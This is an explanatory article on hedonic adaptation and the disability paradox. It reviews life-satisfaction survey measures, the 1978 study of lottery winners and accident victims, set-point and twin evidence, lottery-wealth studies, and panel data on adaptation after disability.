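# Hedonic adaptation, the disability paradox and what life-satisfaction reports show about welfare

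## What life-satisfaction surveys ask and why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Hedonic adaptation occurs when a person's feelings or satisfaction move back towards their earlier level even though the circumstances that changed them persist. The best-known apparent case is the disability paradox: many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, which outsiders do not expect. According to *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people who live with an illness or disability generally rate their quality of life higher than people who only imagine having it. Some people in poverty also report more satisfaction than outsiders expect. Researchers disagree about how much such reports show about how well these people's lives are going. The disagreement matters in practice because by 2023 close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies,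 collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

### The questions

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends this wording to statistical offices: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". Life satisfaction in this sense is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The accompanying notes tell interviewers that the aim is to get respondents' considered judgement rather than their current mood, and that "these days" is deliberately vague.

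Other surveys use the Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965. The polling company Gallup uses it in more than 150 countries. Respondents are asked to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top step is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step is the worst. They then say which step they feel they stand on now.

Cantril's original procedure was longer. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Saad (2002)*, an archive entry for an American survey of 1972, shows that interviewers first asked respondents to describe the best and worst possible lives they could imagine. They then asked for ratings of life five years ago and five years ahead, and finally of life at present. The descriptions gave researchers some idea of what each person meant by 0 and 10. In the short version, respondents choose the two ends without describing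 them, and the words "for you" allow the ends to differ between people and to change after an accident.

The satisfaction question and the ladder are not interchangeable. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) finds that the answers of people asked both in the same survey correlate at 0.63 in Gallup's data from 2007 to 2010 and at 0.56 in a 22-country survey from 2023. Noise in individual answers is part of the reason these correlations fall below 1. *A New Measure of Life Satisfaction* puts the reliability of single satisfaction questions at around 0.7, and if the ladder is about as reliable, two questions about the same thing would correlate at only about 0.7. But this noise should mostly average out at the national level, and in the 2023 survey Egypt still ranked near the top of the 22 countries on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. A simple difference in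 what the two questions mean doesn't explain that gap either, because Egypt's satisfaction rank in another survey is close to its rank on the 2023 ladder.

People answer both questions by judging their life as a whole. Affect, by contrast, is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are from moment to moment. The OECD module measures it by having people rate how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time), even if the day was unusual. Because one unusual day can distort an individual's score, the module suits only surveys of at least 2,000 people. A time-use diary gets closer to the feeling itself. Respondents write down what they did, where and with whom, and rate each episode from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Experience sampling gets closer still, because researchers prompt people several times during the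 day, usually by phone, and ask how they feel right then. A person can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other, for example by being proud of a life that contains a lot of pain, or by having cheerful days in a life they think they have wasted.

### Latent satisfaction and the reporting function

A survey respondent has some level of satisfaction with their life, which researchers call latent satisfaction, and mentally converts it into one of the eleven numbers on the questionnaire. This conversion is called the reporting function.

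Two equally satisfied people may answer 8 and 6 on a life-satisfaction survey because one rates more generously than the other. Similarly, two teachers can agree on how good an essay is, including its rank in the class, but the more generous marker gives it an A and the stricter one gives it a B. Anyone who saw only the marks would think the teachers disagreed about the essay. A person may also become more generous in rating their own life between one survey and the next. Researchers want to know latent satisfaction, h, but observe only the reported number, R = f(h), where f is the reporting function.

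*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reviews experiments that provide some evidence on the shape of f. In these experiments, people who face a vaguely labelled scale divide whatever it covers into equal parts. For example, when Van Praag and colleagues (1988) asked people to attach ages to five labels from "young" to "old", respondents divided the life expectancy of the time into five 15-year stretches. If people treat satisfaction the same way, the meaning of a 7 depends on which levels of satisfaction they assign to 0 and 10.

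The preprint *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews with 100 UK residents about how they chose their life-satisfaction score. Respondents rarely described their use of the scale as linear, and many did not use the top of it. The interviews did support earlier validations of satisfaction scales, so the scores carry information. But major shocks appeared to change what the points on the scale meant, which would make it harder to compare answers from before and after a disabling injury.

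### One pair of answers, four histories

Suppose a woman rates her life satisfaction 7 in a survey, then injures her spinal cord and loses the use of her legs. Three years after the injury, she answers 7 again. A single survey question is only moderately reliable, so the two answers could match by chance, but assume she would have answered 7 on most days in either year. At least four different histories could explain the second 7.

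Her circumstances may have improved again. She has learned to use a wheelchair, moved to a house without stairs, found work she can do sitting down and made new friends. She still cannot walk, but she has found other ways to regain much of what the injury took from her, and her satisfaction has recovered too. We can call this *restored circumstances*. Strictly speaking, it isn't hedonic adaptation, because her satisfaction recovered in response to improvements in her life.

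Another possibility is that her feelings recovered even though her circumstances have changed little since she left hospital. She thought about the loss constantly in the first year and now thinks about it a few times a week. These *recovered feelings* are hedonic adaptation in the strict sense. Prati and Senik explain that the idea draws on physiology, where homeostasis is the body's tendency to restore balance after a disturbance. Set-point theories go further and hold that each person returns to their own level of happiness after both good and bad events.

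Or she may have lowered her standard, which is a *reference-point shift*. Before the injury she judged her life against her colleagues' lives and her own plans. Now she judges it against her first months in hospital, or against patients who fared worse, and by that measure it is going well. She is truly more satisfied than she would be under the old standard. The economist Richard Easterlin built a model of this type for income, in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to. If the injury reduces what the woman has by three units, and she later lowers her aspirations by three units, the gap and her satisfaction return to what they were before the injury.

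The remaining possibility is *rescaling*, in which she is less satisfied than before the injury but uses the scale differently. In intensive care she learned how bad a life can get, so her 0 now stands for something much worse than it used to, and she gives a 7 to a level of satisfaction she would once have called a 5. Health researchers call this recalibration. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points to the underlying difficulty, which is that self-reports have no external standard of known accuracy, so each respondent is their own standard, and that standard can change. This can happen even with a sensation as immediate as pain. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* retells an example from the US National Research Council, in which a person with chronic pain rated it 7 out of 10, went through the worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards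 rated the same chronic pain 5.

A reference-point shift and rescaling both begin with a changed standard, and people confuse them easily. The difference lies in where the standard enters. Write c for the woman's circumstances and s for her standard. In a reference-point shift the standard acts on satisfaction itself:

R = f(h(c, s))

In rescaling it acts only on the reporting:

R = f(h(c), s)

So in one case she needs less to be satisfied, and in the other she gives a higher score to the same level of satisfaction. The two equations follow Prati and Senik, who study the opposite case, in which average reported satisfaction stays flat over decades while incomes rise. One explanation is that people's aspirations rose with their incomes and kept them from becoming more satisfied (the "hedonic treadmill", a label that covers both recovered feelings and shifted reference points). The other is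 that people did become more satisfied but applied a stricter standard when scoring their lives. Prati and Senik call the two explanations "observationally equivalent" and say that no study has definitively separated them. They also see little reason to think that only one of them operates. The woman's second 7 could likewise easily reflect a mixture of all four.

### What would tell the four apart

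The easiest explanation to check is that her circumstances were restored. Researchers would need records of her income, work, mobility, hours of care and close relationships from before the injury, shortly after it and three years later. If none of these had improved since the low point, this would be an unlikely explanation for her rating of 7.

Diaries or experience sampling from the same dates would help show whether her feelings have recovered. If her days are as pleasant as they were before the injury, while her circumstances remain much worse, her feelings have recovered. If her days are still worse and only her overall judgement has returned to 7, a changed standard or a changed scale becomes more likely. Affect data are weaker evidence against a reference-point shift, because a woman who expects less may also feel less frustration from hour to hour. People can also recalibrate their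 ratings of feelings, as the kidney-stone case shows.

Researchers could also bring back Cantril's open questions and ask her, before and after the injury, to describe the best and worst lives she can imagine for herself. A change in her descriptions would be good evidence that her standard had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the new standard had altered her satisfaction or only how she rates it.

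The usual tool for catching rescaling is the retrospective rating, which health researchers call the then-test. Three years after the injury, the interviewer asks how satisfied she was *before* it. The OECD offers a question of this sort about life one year ago. The attraction is that she gives both ratings on today's scale. Suppose she answers 9. At the time she had said 7, so her old 7 seems to be worth 9 in today's marks, and her present 7 is then a fall of two points that the original pair of answers did not reveal. (Turning such gaps into a corrected series takes a formula and an assumption about how memory errs.)

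Easterlin objected to reading retrospective ratings this way, and his objection also applies to the injury case. He argued that people rate their past by recalling their old circumstances and using their current standard to infer how satisfied they were, rather than by remembering the satisfaction itself. The woman would remember that she could walk, apply her new, lower standard, and answer 9, which is also the answer rescaling would produce. Her retrospective rating can distinguish a reference-point shift from rescaling only if she at least partly remembers how satisfied she was, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that they need this assumption.

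Questions that approach satisfaction indirectly depend less on memory. *A New Measure of Life Satisfaction* introduces a six-item scale in which three items ask directly about satisfaction and three ask about envy of other people's lives, regret over the past and the wish to change course. The reasoning is that a person who reports near-maximum satisfaction but also a lot of regret and envy should get only a middling score. If the injured woman still answers 7 but envies and regrets far more than she used to, that counts towards rescaling. It is unclear how often this would help. Among the 504 people in the first trial of the scale, the factors underlying the direct and indirect items had a correlation of −0.94, so for most respondents the indirect items added little. They would help in the unusual cases where the two sets of answers conflict, and a person three years after a spinal injury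 might be one of those.

Interviews are less decisive than one might hope. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview-based research, includes a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which some patients forgot to mention changes. Many said very little or used different words for the same problem on different occasions.

Researchers have a fair chance of identifying restored circumstances and some chance of identifying recovered feelings. The other two histories, reference-point shifts and rescaling, are harder to identify. The case for rescaling would be most convincing if the retrospective rating, the diaries and the indirect items all indicated a loss.

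### Evidence about welfare, or a record of it

Even if everyone had all this information and agreed on what had happened to the woman, they could still disagree about whether her welfare had recovered, because people use satisfaction reports in two ways.

A life-satisfaction report can be used as *evidence* about welfare, much as a doctor uses a patient's account of her symptoms, which is useful but fallible and can be outweighed by other evidence. It can also be used as a *record of what welfare consists in*. On this view, for a person's life to go well is for her to be satisfied with it. An economist who holds this view could still doubt that an answer of 7 matches her latent satisfaction, but could not accept that she is satisfied and also say that she is mistaken about how well off she is. The OECD does not treat satisfaction as the whole of welfare. Its framework includes subjective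 well-being as one component of well-being, alongside income, health, safety and social connections.

Which use is right depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, and philosophers give a few kinds of answer. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Life-satisfaction theories hold that what matters is the person's satisfaction with their life as a whole. Objective theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship or freedom, are good for people regardless of their attitudes toward them. The table applies each theory to the woman's second 7.

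| Would it be a real recovery of welfare? | Restored circumstances | Recovered feelings | Reference-point shift | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, if her days feel better for it | Yes | Only if her days feel better for it | No |
| Desire theories | Yes, if she wanted what she regained | Only as far as she wanted to feel better | Only if her desires changed along with her standard | No |
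| Life-satisfaction theories | Yes | Yes, if her overall judgement recovered too | Yes | No |
| Objective theories | Yes, for whatever she regained that is on the list of goods | Only if pleasure is on the list | No | No |

On every theory of welfare, an unchanged answer produced by rescaling is no evidence of recovery, so people with opposed views of welfare have the same reason to want rescaling detected. Her days might be pleasant or her desires satisfied, but the second 7 would not be evidence of it. There is also little disagreement about restored circumstances. The theories differ over recovered feelings and most sharply over the reference-point shift, which counts as a full recovery on a plain life-satisfaction theory and as no recovery on an objective theory.

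Objective theorists usually illustrate their worry with the happy slave. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about whose ratings of health to trust, quotes the example from a 2012 article by Wolff and colleagues: a slave may be happy, and may even prefer slavery to freedom, and still have real interests that slavery undermines. If that is right, it counts against relying on people's preferences as well as their satisfaction. The injured woman has also adjusted to a restriction, but nobody imposes hers, and if no treatment could restore her legs, a lower standard may be a sensible response to the facts.

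## Lottery winners and paralysed accident victims in the 1978 study

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls who had experienced neither. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, although many later accounts claim otherwise. People who argue that someone with a spinal injury will be as happy as ever within a year or so often cite this study.

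### Who took part and what they answered

Each winner had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery. The controls lived in roughly the same areas as the winners, and the researchers found them through the phone book. The accident victims were full-time patients at a rehabilitation institute, 11 of them paraplegic (paralysed in the legs) and 18 quadriplegic (paralysed in all four limbs). Their accidents had happened within about the past year, and they had given their answers in interviews for an earlier study.

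The World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* puts non-response at 48% among the winners, 41% among the controls and 15% among the victims. Interviewers questioned the victims in person and most of the others by phone.

Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5 for three periods. The first was the present stage of their life. The second was the time before the win or the accident, or six months earlier for the controls. The third was a couple of years ahead. They also rated how much they enjoyed everyday activities such as eating breakfast, watching television and talking with a friend. The mean ratings were:

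| Group | Past | Present | Expected | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners (22) | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The victims' present happiness was a little above the scale's midpoint of 2.5 but 0.86 points below the controls', a statistically significant difference. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from the 1978 data that this difference was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call a large effect. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about three quarters of the controls were happier than the average victim.

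The victims also rated their past happiness much higher than the controls rated theirs. Brickman and colleagues concluded that the victims were idealising their old lives, and that this did not make them happier in the present. The same pattern could arise if the victims had come to use the rating scale differently since the accident. Or the victims may really have been happier than the controls before the accident. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no ratings from before the injuries.

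The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday activities. The researchers had predicted both results. They expected ordinary pleasures to seem dull next to the thrill of winning (contrast), and they expected the new pleasures bought with the money to wear off (habituation). If contrast works in both directions, everyday activities should be more enjoyable after a catastrophe, but the accident victims enjoyed them no more than the controls did.

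A second study in the same paper tested whether the winners answered as they did because lottery players differ from other people, or because the lottery had been mentioned to them. It found no sign of either. There was no similar check on the accident victims' answers.

### How the victims came to be "equally happy"

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert told a TED audience that a year after the event, "lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy with their lives", according to the transcript on Amara. Harvard Gazette's *Happiness is…* (2009) repeated a newspaper item saying that paraplegics are "just about as happy as lottery winners" after one year. But in the study's data, the winners' happiness was 1.04 points higher than the accident victims' on a scale from 0 to 5. In *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, Collins quotes Gilbert's later admission that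 he had misstated the facts about the study.

The study does support a weaker claim, that the victims were probably happier than most people would guess and, on average, not miserable. Diener and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that the victims adapted. Most people in most circumstances rate themselves above the midpoint, so a rating above the midpoint is not evidence of recovery. Outsiders may have expected a lower rating only because they are bad at guessing. Diener and colleagues also point out that several reviews have since found people with spinal cord injuries to be less happy than the general population, by a moderate to large amount. Many of the studies behind those reviews appeared in rehabilitation journals, which psychologists writing about adaptation rarely cited.

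The deeper problem is that adaptation is a change over time and the study measured each person once. Suppose that the victims had been about as happy as the controls before their accidents. Then they had lost something like 0.86 points. If their own memories are accurate, they had lost 1.45. If they had been unhappy people to begin with, averaging 3.0, they had lost almost nothing. All three histories fit the 2.96 equally well. Nor can a single interview show which way the victims were heading. They were still in hospital, and 2.96 might have been a stage on the way up from something much lower, or the level at which they would stay. (Panel surveys that began before people became disabled can address this, and for severe disability they find large and lasting drops in satisfaction.)

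The study doesn't support the claim of full recovery, but it also can't show that the victims would never recover. Recruitment and interview methods differed so much that even the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Adaptation levels and set points

The idea that people return to their earlier level of happiness is older than the 1978 study. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against the level they are used to, which he called the adaptation level. Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness in 1971 and coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill". As Diener and colleagues describe Brickman and Campbell's theory, emotions work a bit like the sense of smell. People notice a new scent at once but stop noticing it within minutes, which leaves their attention free for whatever comes next.

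A simple version of the theory can be written in two lines, where h is happiness, c is the person's circumstances, a is the level they are used to, and b is where their feelings settle when nothing has changed for a while:

h(t) = b + c(t) − a(t)

a(t+1) = a(t) + k × (c(t) − a(t))

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of adaptation. If k is 0.5 and an injury permanently worsens someone's circumstances by 4 units, their happiness drops to 4 units below b, then recovers to 2, 1 and 0.5 units below b in the following periods. Eventually the injury makes no difference to their happiness. The same is true of winning the lottery and of anything a government might do to improve people's lives.

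Brickman and Campbell thought b was neutral, so everyone would drift back to feeling neither good nor bad. Set-point theory keeps the rest of the model but gives each person their own b, which depends largely on temperament. The best-known evidence for this comes from studies of twins.

### What the twin evidence implies

Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins. Family income, education, socioeconomic status, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variance in well-being, while genetic differences were associated with 44% to 52%. Such estimates come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share only about half. If identical twins are much more alike in well-being, even when they grew up in different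 homes, genes are the likely reason.

They also retested smaller groups of twins after 4.5 and 10 years, which let them separate the lasting part of a person's score from the part that comes and goes. They estimated the heritability of the lasting part at close to 80%. They suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, though Lykken later took this back.

The New York Times (1996) quoted Howard Weiss, a psychologist at Purdue University, who warned against relying on a heritability estimate from a single study. Even if the estimates are right, they show much less about change than the comparison with height suggests.

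Heritability is the share of the *differences* between people, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. It isn't the share of anyone's happiness that is fixed. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries as children's diets improved. If everyone's well-being rose by one point, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the heritability.

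Rare events also explain very little of the variation in a population, even when they greatly affect the people they happen to. Suppose that 1 person in 500 has a disability that permanently lowers their well-being by a full standard deviation. The disability then explains 0.002 × 0.998 × 1², or about 0.2%, of the variance in the population. Researchers who found that 0.2% in a twin study could conclude that disability hardly matters, although every disabled person in the sample had suffered a large, permanent loss. The 80% figure is also limited because it describes only what stayed stable between the tests. Measuring how much people's well-being changes over ten years requires data that follow the same people.

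### Five revisions to the treadmill

Diener and colleagues had such data, mainly from long-running surveys in Germany and Australia. They proposed five changes to the theory:

1. The level to which people return is positive rather than neutral. In one review of studies, about three quarters of the samples reported more pleasant than unpleasant feelings. In the model above, b is usually greater than zero.
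2. Different people have different set points, partly because of inborn temperament. This is where the twin evidence comes in.
3. One person can have several set points, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move separately. In the Australian data, both pleasant and unpleasant feelings declined with age. People's levels of unpleasant feeling were about as stable over eight years as over two (correlations of 0.48 and 0.44), while the correlation for pleasant feelings fell from 0.37 to 0.23.
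4. Set points can change. Over 17 years of the German survey, 24% of respondents ended up at a significantly different level of satisfaction from where they started, comparing the first five years with the last five. For 9% the change was about two standard deviations or more.
5. People differ in how much they adapt to the same event. Germans who married were, on average, soon back at their earlier satisfaction, but that average combined people who stayed happier for years with people who ended up less satisfied than before.

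The fourth revision weakens the original theory the most. Widowed people in the German survey took about eight years to get almost back to their earlier level of satisfaction. People who divorced or lost their jobs also showed long-lasting changes in satisfaction. These studies followed people from before the event, which Brickman and colleagues could not do, and they show that people adapt to some events but adapt only partly or slowly to others.

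If the set point can move, it is less clear what the theory claims. When a widow's satisfaction stays low for ten years, a defender of the theory can say that she has acquired a new set point, and it is hard to think of a result that could not be explained this way. It is more useful to ask how far and how fast people recover from a particular event. Researchers can use panel data to measure this for *reported* satisfaction, although part of any recovery could come from people using the scale differently.

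### Larger lottery studies

Oswald and Winkelmann challenged the 1978 finding about winners in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (2019), a chapter subtitled "Overturning Brickman". Using German panel data, they found that winning raised people's satisfaction with both their income and their life, especially after big wins. Their data covered 342 people who had won at least $2,770, according to Newser's *Winning the Lottery Is No Curse*. An earlier analysis of the same survey, with 198 people, showed an unexpected pattern. World Database of Happiness' *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* lists changes after a large win of −0.24 points at around six months, −0.28 at around eighteen months and +0.20 in the third year. Hedonic adaptation would predict the reverse, an early gain that fades, but with so few people the pattern could be noise.

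The best evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, in which Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) analysed survey answers from 3,362 lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. The letter inviting players to take part did not mention lotteries. In one of the lotteries, the researchers matched each big winner to non-winning players of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets in the same month. In the others, they compared winners whose prizes were then decided by a further draw. The size of the prize within each group was therefore a matter of luck, so people who won a lot and people who won little should have been equally happy beforehand on average. This makes the missing "before" rating matter much less.

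Life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 won. That is about 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale, so a $400,000 prize would add roughly 0.3 points. The effect showed no sign of fading, and was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. Satisfaction with personal finances seems to explain most of the effect. The effects on happiness (0.016) and on an index of mental health (0.013) were smaller, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

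The study by Lindqvist and colleagues shows that winners' life satisfaction does not fully adapt, even after a decade. But the 1978 interviewers asked about happiness, and on that measure the two studies agree closely. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the 1978 result to the same units and got 0.014 per $100,000, compared with 0.016 in their own study. The conversion assumes that each extra dollar adds the same amount of happiness. That is doubtful for prizes as large as those in the 1978 study, which averaged $1.18 million in 2011 dollars.

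The agreement does not show that the 1978 study was precise. Multiplying the converted figure and its margin of error by the average prize gives a total effect of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.75. Winning could therefore have raised happiness by as much as the gap between the accident victims and the controls, and a study with 22 winners might still have found no significant difference.

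Small samples can mislead in the other direction too. Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, studied Britons with medium-sized lottery wins. Their result implies a gain in mental health of almost 3 standard deviations per $100,000, which is hard to believe. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so the significant results among small lottery studies probably exaggerate the benefit.

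It is unclear why winners would become more satisfied with their lives without becoming much happier. They may have got used to the money emotionally while still judging, correctly, that they were better off, or the money may never have made them feel much better. The Swedish survey can't separate these possibilities because it included nobody within five years of a win. Rescaling could also hide part of the winners' gain in satisfaction, even though the prizes were random.

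We can infer little about the accident victims from evidence about lottery winners. Lindqvist and colleagues caution that losing wealth may affect people differently from gaining it, and paralysis differs from a lottery win in much more than being a loss rather than a gain.

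## People surveyed before and after becoming disabled

Panel surveys supply the earlier ratings that the 1978 study lacked. Interviewers ask the same people the same questions every year, and some respondents become disabled while the survey is running. Researchers can then compare those respondents' answers from before and after they became disabled.

Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ratings also removes the effect of some people habitually rating their lives more generously than others. This works only if each person keeps using the scale in the same way. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that panel studies may overestimate adaptation because they cannot account for changes in how people use the scale.

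National panels have another advantage, which the psychologist Richard Lucas describes in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007). People recruited for a study because of a disability may answer as they think a disabled person should. This is less of a problem in national panels because they cover many topics and recruit from the whole population.

### Lasting drops in Germany and Britain

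Lucas also published the best-known panel study of disability in 2007. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five years after. Well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and Lucas found little adaptation afterwards. On the German survey's 0 to 10 scale, where a standard deviation is about 1.9 points, that would be a drop of roughly 0.75 to 2.4 points. According to Lucas's review, people with severe disabilities ended up more than one standard deviation below their own earlier level, with no sign of a rebound.

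The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, a blog post about the study, describes the result slightly differently, as a large decline in life satisfaction in the first year followed by a partial recovery. The losses remained when Lucas controlled for changes in employment and income, so lost wages cannot fully explain them.

Anusic, Yap and Lucas (2014) explain in *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* that Lucas kept only people who stayed disabled for the rest of their time in the survey and who took part for at least three years after onset. This makes sense in a study of adaptation, because otherwise some people's satisfaction would rise because their disability had gone away. But the rule does not exclude people whose disability got worse. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a book chapter on well-being research, points out that many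 of the people in Lucas's study were older adults whose health was failing. Some may have been in the general decline that often precedes death. It would be unsurprising if they did not adapt, and their answers are a poor guide to how a 30-year-old would adjust to a stable injury.

### Oswald and Powdthavee's regression

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) read the British survey differently. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, they estimated that people regain about half of the satisfaction they initially lose after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

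The British survey measures life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled if they described their current situation as long-term sick or disabled. They classed the disability as moderate if the person could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes, and as severe if the person was unable to do one or more of these things. Average satisfaction was 5.28 among people without a disability, 4.69 among the moderately disabled and 4.05 among the severely disabled.

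The simplest evidence of recovery comes from 61 people who became disabled and stayed disabled for at least two more years. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset and 4.1 two years later. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the rise was not (p = 0.29). Satisfaction fell by almost 2 points and then recovered by a little over half of that among the people whose disability came from an accident, but there were only ten of them, too few to support a conclusion.

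To use more of the data, Oswald and Powdthavee estimated a regression. In words, a person's satisfaction this year depends on whether they are disabled now, how much of the past three years they spent disabled, the combination of the two, and other circumstances such as age, income and marital status. In symbols:

LS(i,t) = α₀ + α₁D(i,t) + α₂P(i,t) + α₃[D(i,t) × P(i,t)] + γX(i,t) + ε(i,t)

LS(i,t) is the satisfaction of person i in year t. D is 1 if the person is disabled that year and 0 if not. P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. X stands for the other circumstances and ε for everything the equation leaves out.

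The coefficient α₁ is the immediate effect of becoming disabled on life satisfaction. α₂ is the effect of past disability on someone who is no longer disabled, and α₂ + α₃ is the additional effect of three years' experience of disability on someone who still is. If that sum is positive, satisfaction has partly recovered.

Take a woman who becomes severely disabled in 2000 and remains so. In the version of the regression that Oswald and Powdthavee rely on, α₁ is −0.600, α₂ is −0.055 and α₃ is +0.249. In 2000, P is 0 and the effect on her satisfaction is −0.600. In 2001, P is 1/3 and the effect is

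−0.600 + 1/3 × (−0.055 + 0.249) = −0.535

Her case continues in the table's "fixed effects" column. The table also gives figures for a moderate disability, and for a severe disability under the alternative "random effects" method.

| Year | Share of past three years disabled | Severe, fixed effects | Moderate, fixed effects | Severe, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.41 | −0.96 |
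| 2001 | 1/3 | −0.54 | −0.34 | −0.99 |
| 2002 | 2/3 | −0.47 | −0.27 | −1.02 |
| 2003 | 1 | −0.41 | −0.20 | −1.06 |

By 2003 she has regained 0.194 of the 0.600 points she lost, or 32%. With a moderate disability she would have regained 52%, but that figure is less certain because its α₃ estimate (0.266, standard error 0.140) isn't significant at the 5% level.

The smooth path results partly from the equation. P weights each of the past three years equally and excludes anything earlier, so the estimated recovery has to come in equal steps and stop in 2003. The woman's actual recovery might have come mostly in the first year, or continued until 2006. Oswald and Powdthavee tried a six-year window and got similar results, although the remaining loss was sometimes about 0.1 points smaller.

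They also considered whether people's health had improved, rather than their attitude to it. They tried to limit this effect by looking at people who kept reporting a disability, but a reported disability may have become milder. Health can also get worse, which would hide some adaptation. A separate measure of psychological distress in the same survey also showed a recovery, which is some evidence that feelings improved as well as overall judgements.

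### Why the same survey gives two answers

The last column of the table shows no recovery. It uses the same people, answers and equation as the fixed-effects column for severe disability, but a different method. Oswald and Powdthavee think this difference explains much of their disagreement with Lucas.

A fixed-effects model gives each person their own baseline, so only changes within a person's life count towards the estimates. With random effects, differences between people count too, on the assumption that people's unmeasured traits, such as a gloomy temperament, are unrelated to the circumstances in the equation, including disability.

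That assumption looks false here. The people in the group of 61 rated their lives at about 4.8 before they became disabled, half a point below the average for people without a disability. Suppose a man has always been at 4.3, falls to 3.3 when he becomes disabled and climbs back to 3.8. He has regained half of his loss but is still 1.5 points below a typical non-disabled person at 5.3, and 1 point of that gap was there before his disability. If people with long histories of disability tend to have low baselines, the random-effects estimate of disability's lasting effect will include part of that earlier gap.

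The coefficients fit this explanation. The estimated effect of past disability, α₂, is −0.655 with random effects and only −0.055 with fixed effects. The 129 people who reported a disability in every year of the survey can't contribute to the fixed-effects estimates of disability, because their status never changed, but they can lower the random-effects estimates for long-term disability.

Fixed effects are therefore the better choice for measuring adaptation in this regression, but this doesn't settle the dispute with Lucas. Oswald and Powdthavee describe his "multi-level" models as closer to random effects, yet he studied people who became disabled and had their ratings from before onset, so permanent differences between disabled and non-disabled people should have been less of a problem. Oswald and Powdthavee also fitted a multi-level model to 248 people in the German survey and still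 found adaptation. They admit they could not resolve all the differences between the two analyses.

Another possible reason is the choice of baseline. Many disabilities develop slowly, and satisfaction may start to fall years before a respondent first reports a disability. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 5.2 five years before onset, 4.8 the year before, 3.7 at onset and 4.1 two years later. If the baseline is 4.8, she has regained 0.4 of the 1.1 points she lost, or 36%, and the remaining loss is 0.7 points. If the baseline is 5.2, she has regained only 27%, and the remaining loss is 1.1 points. Oswald and Powdthavee's main regression counts every year without a disability towards a person's baseline, including years of declining health just before onset. They acknowledge that gradual illness makes the estimated effect of disability smaller.

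The results also depend on whose answers are averaged. Oswald and Powdthavee's 2005 working paper followed 200 newly disabled people from the same survey for at least three years. Their average satisfaction was a little over 4.2 the year before onset, 3.9 at onset and nearly 4.1 a year later. The initial drop was about 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for the 61 people in the later version, who needed at least five consecutive years of answers. Because changing the selection rule can more than triple the drop, any precise percentage for adaptation deserves caution.

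The two papers agree more than their abstracts suggest, since neither found a full return to the earlier level of satisfaction in its main results. Oswald and Powdthavee make a good case that British respondents' reported satisfaction recovered somewhat after the first year, and Lucas that a loss persisted. The size of that loss is less clear. Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate for severe disability after three years is about 0.3 standard deviations, while Lucas's is more than 1. The estimates may differ partly because the papers counted different people as severely disabled.

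### People who leave the survey

Average life satisfaction in a panel survey can appear to recover after disability because the least satisfied people drop out. If five disabled respondents rate their satisfaction at 3 and five rate it at 5, the average is 4. If three of those at 3 then die or go into hospital and leave the survey, the average of those who remain rises to about 4.4, although nobody's satisfaction has changed.

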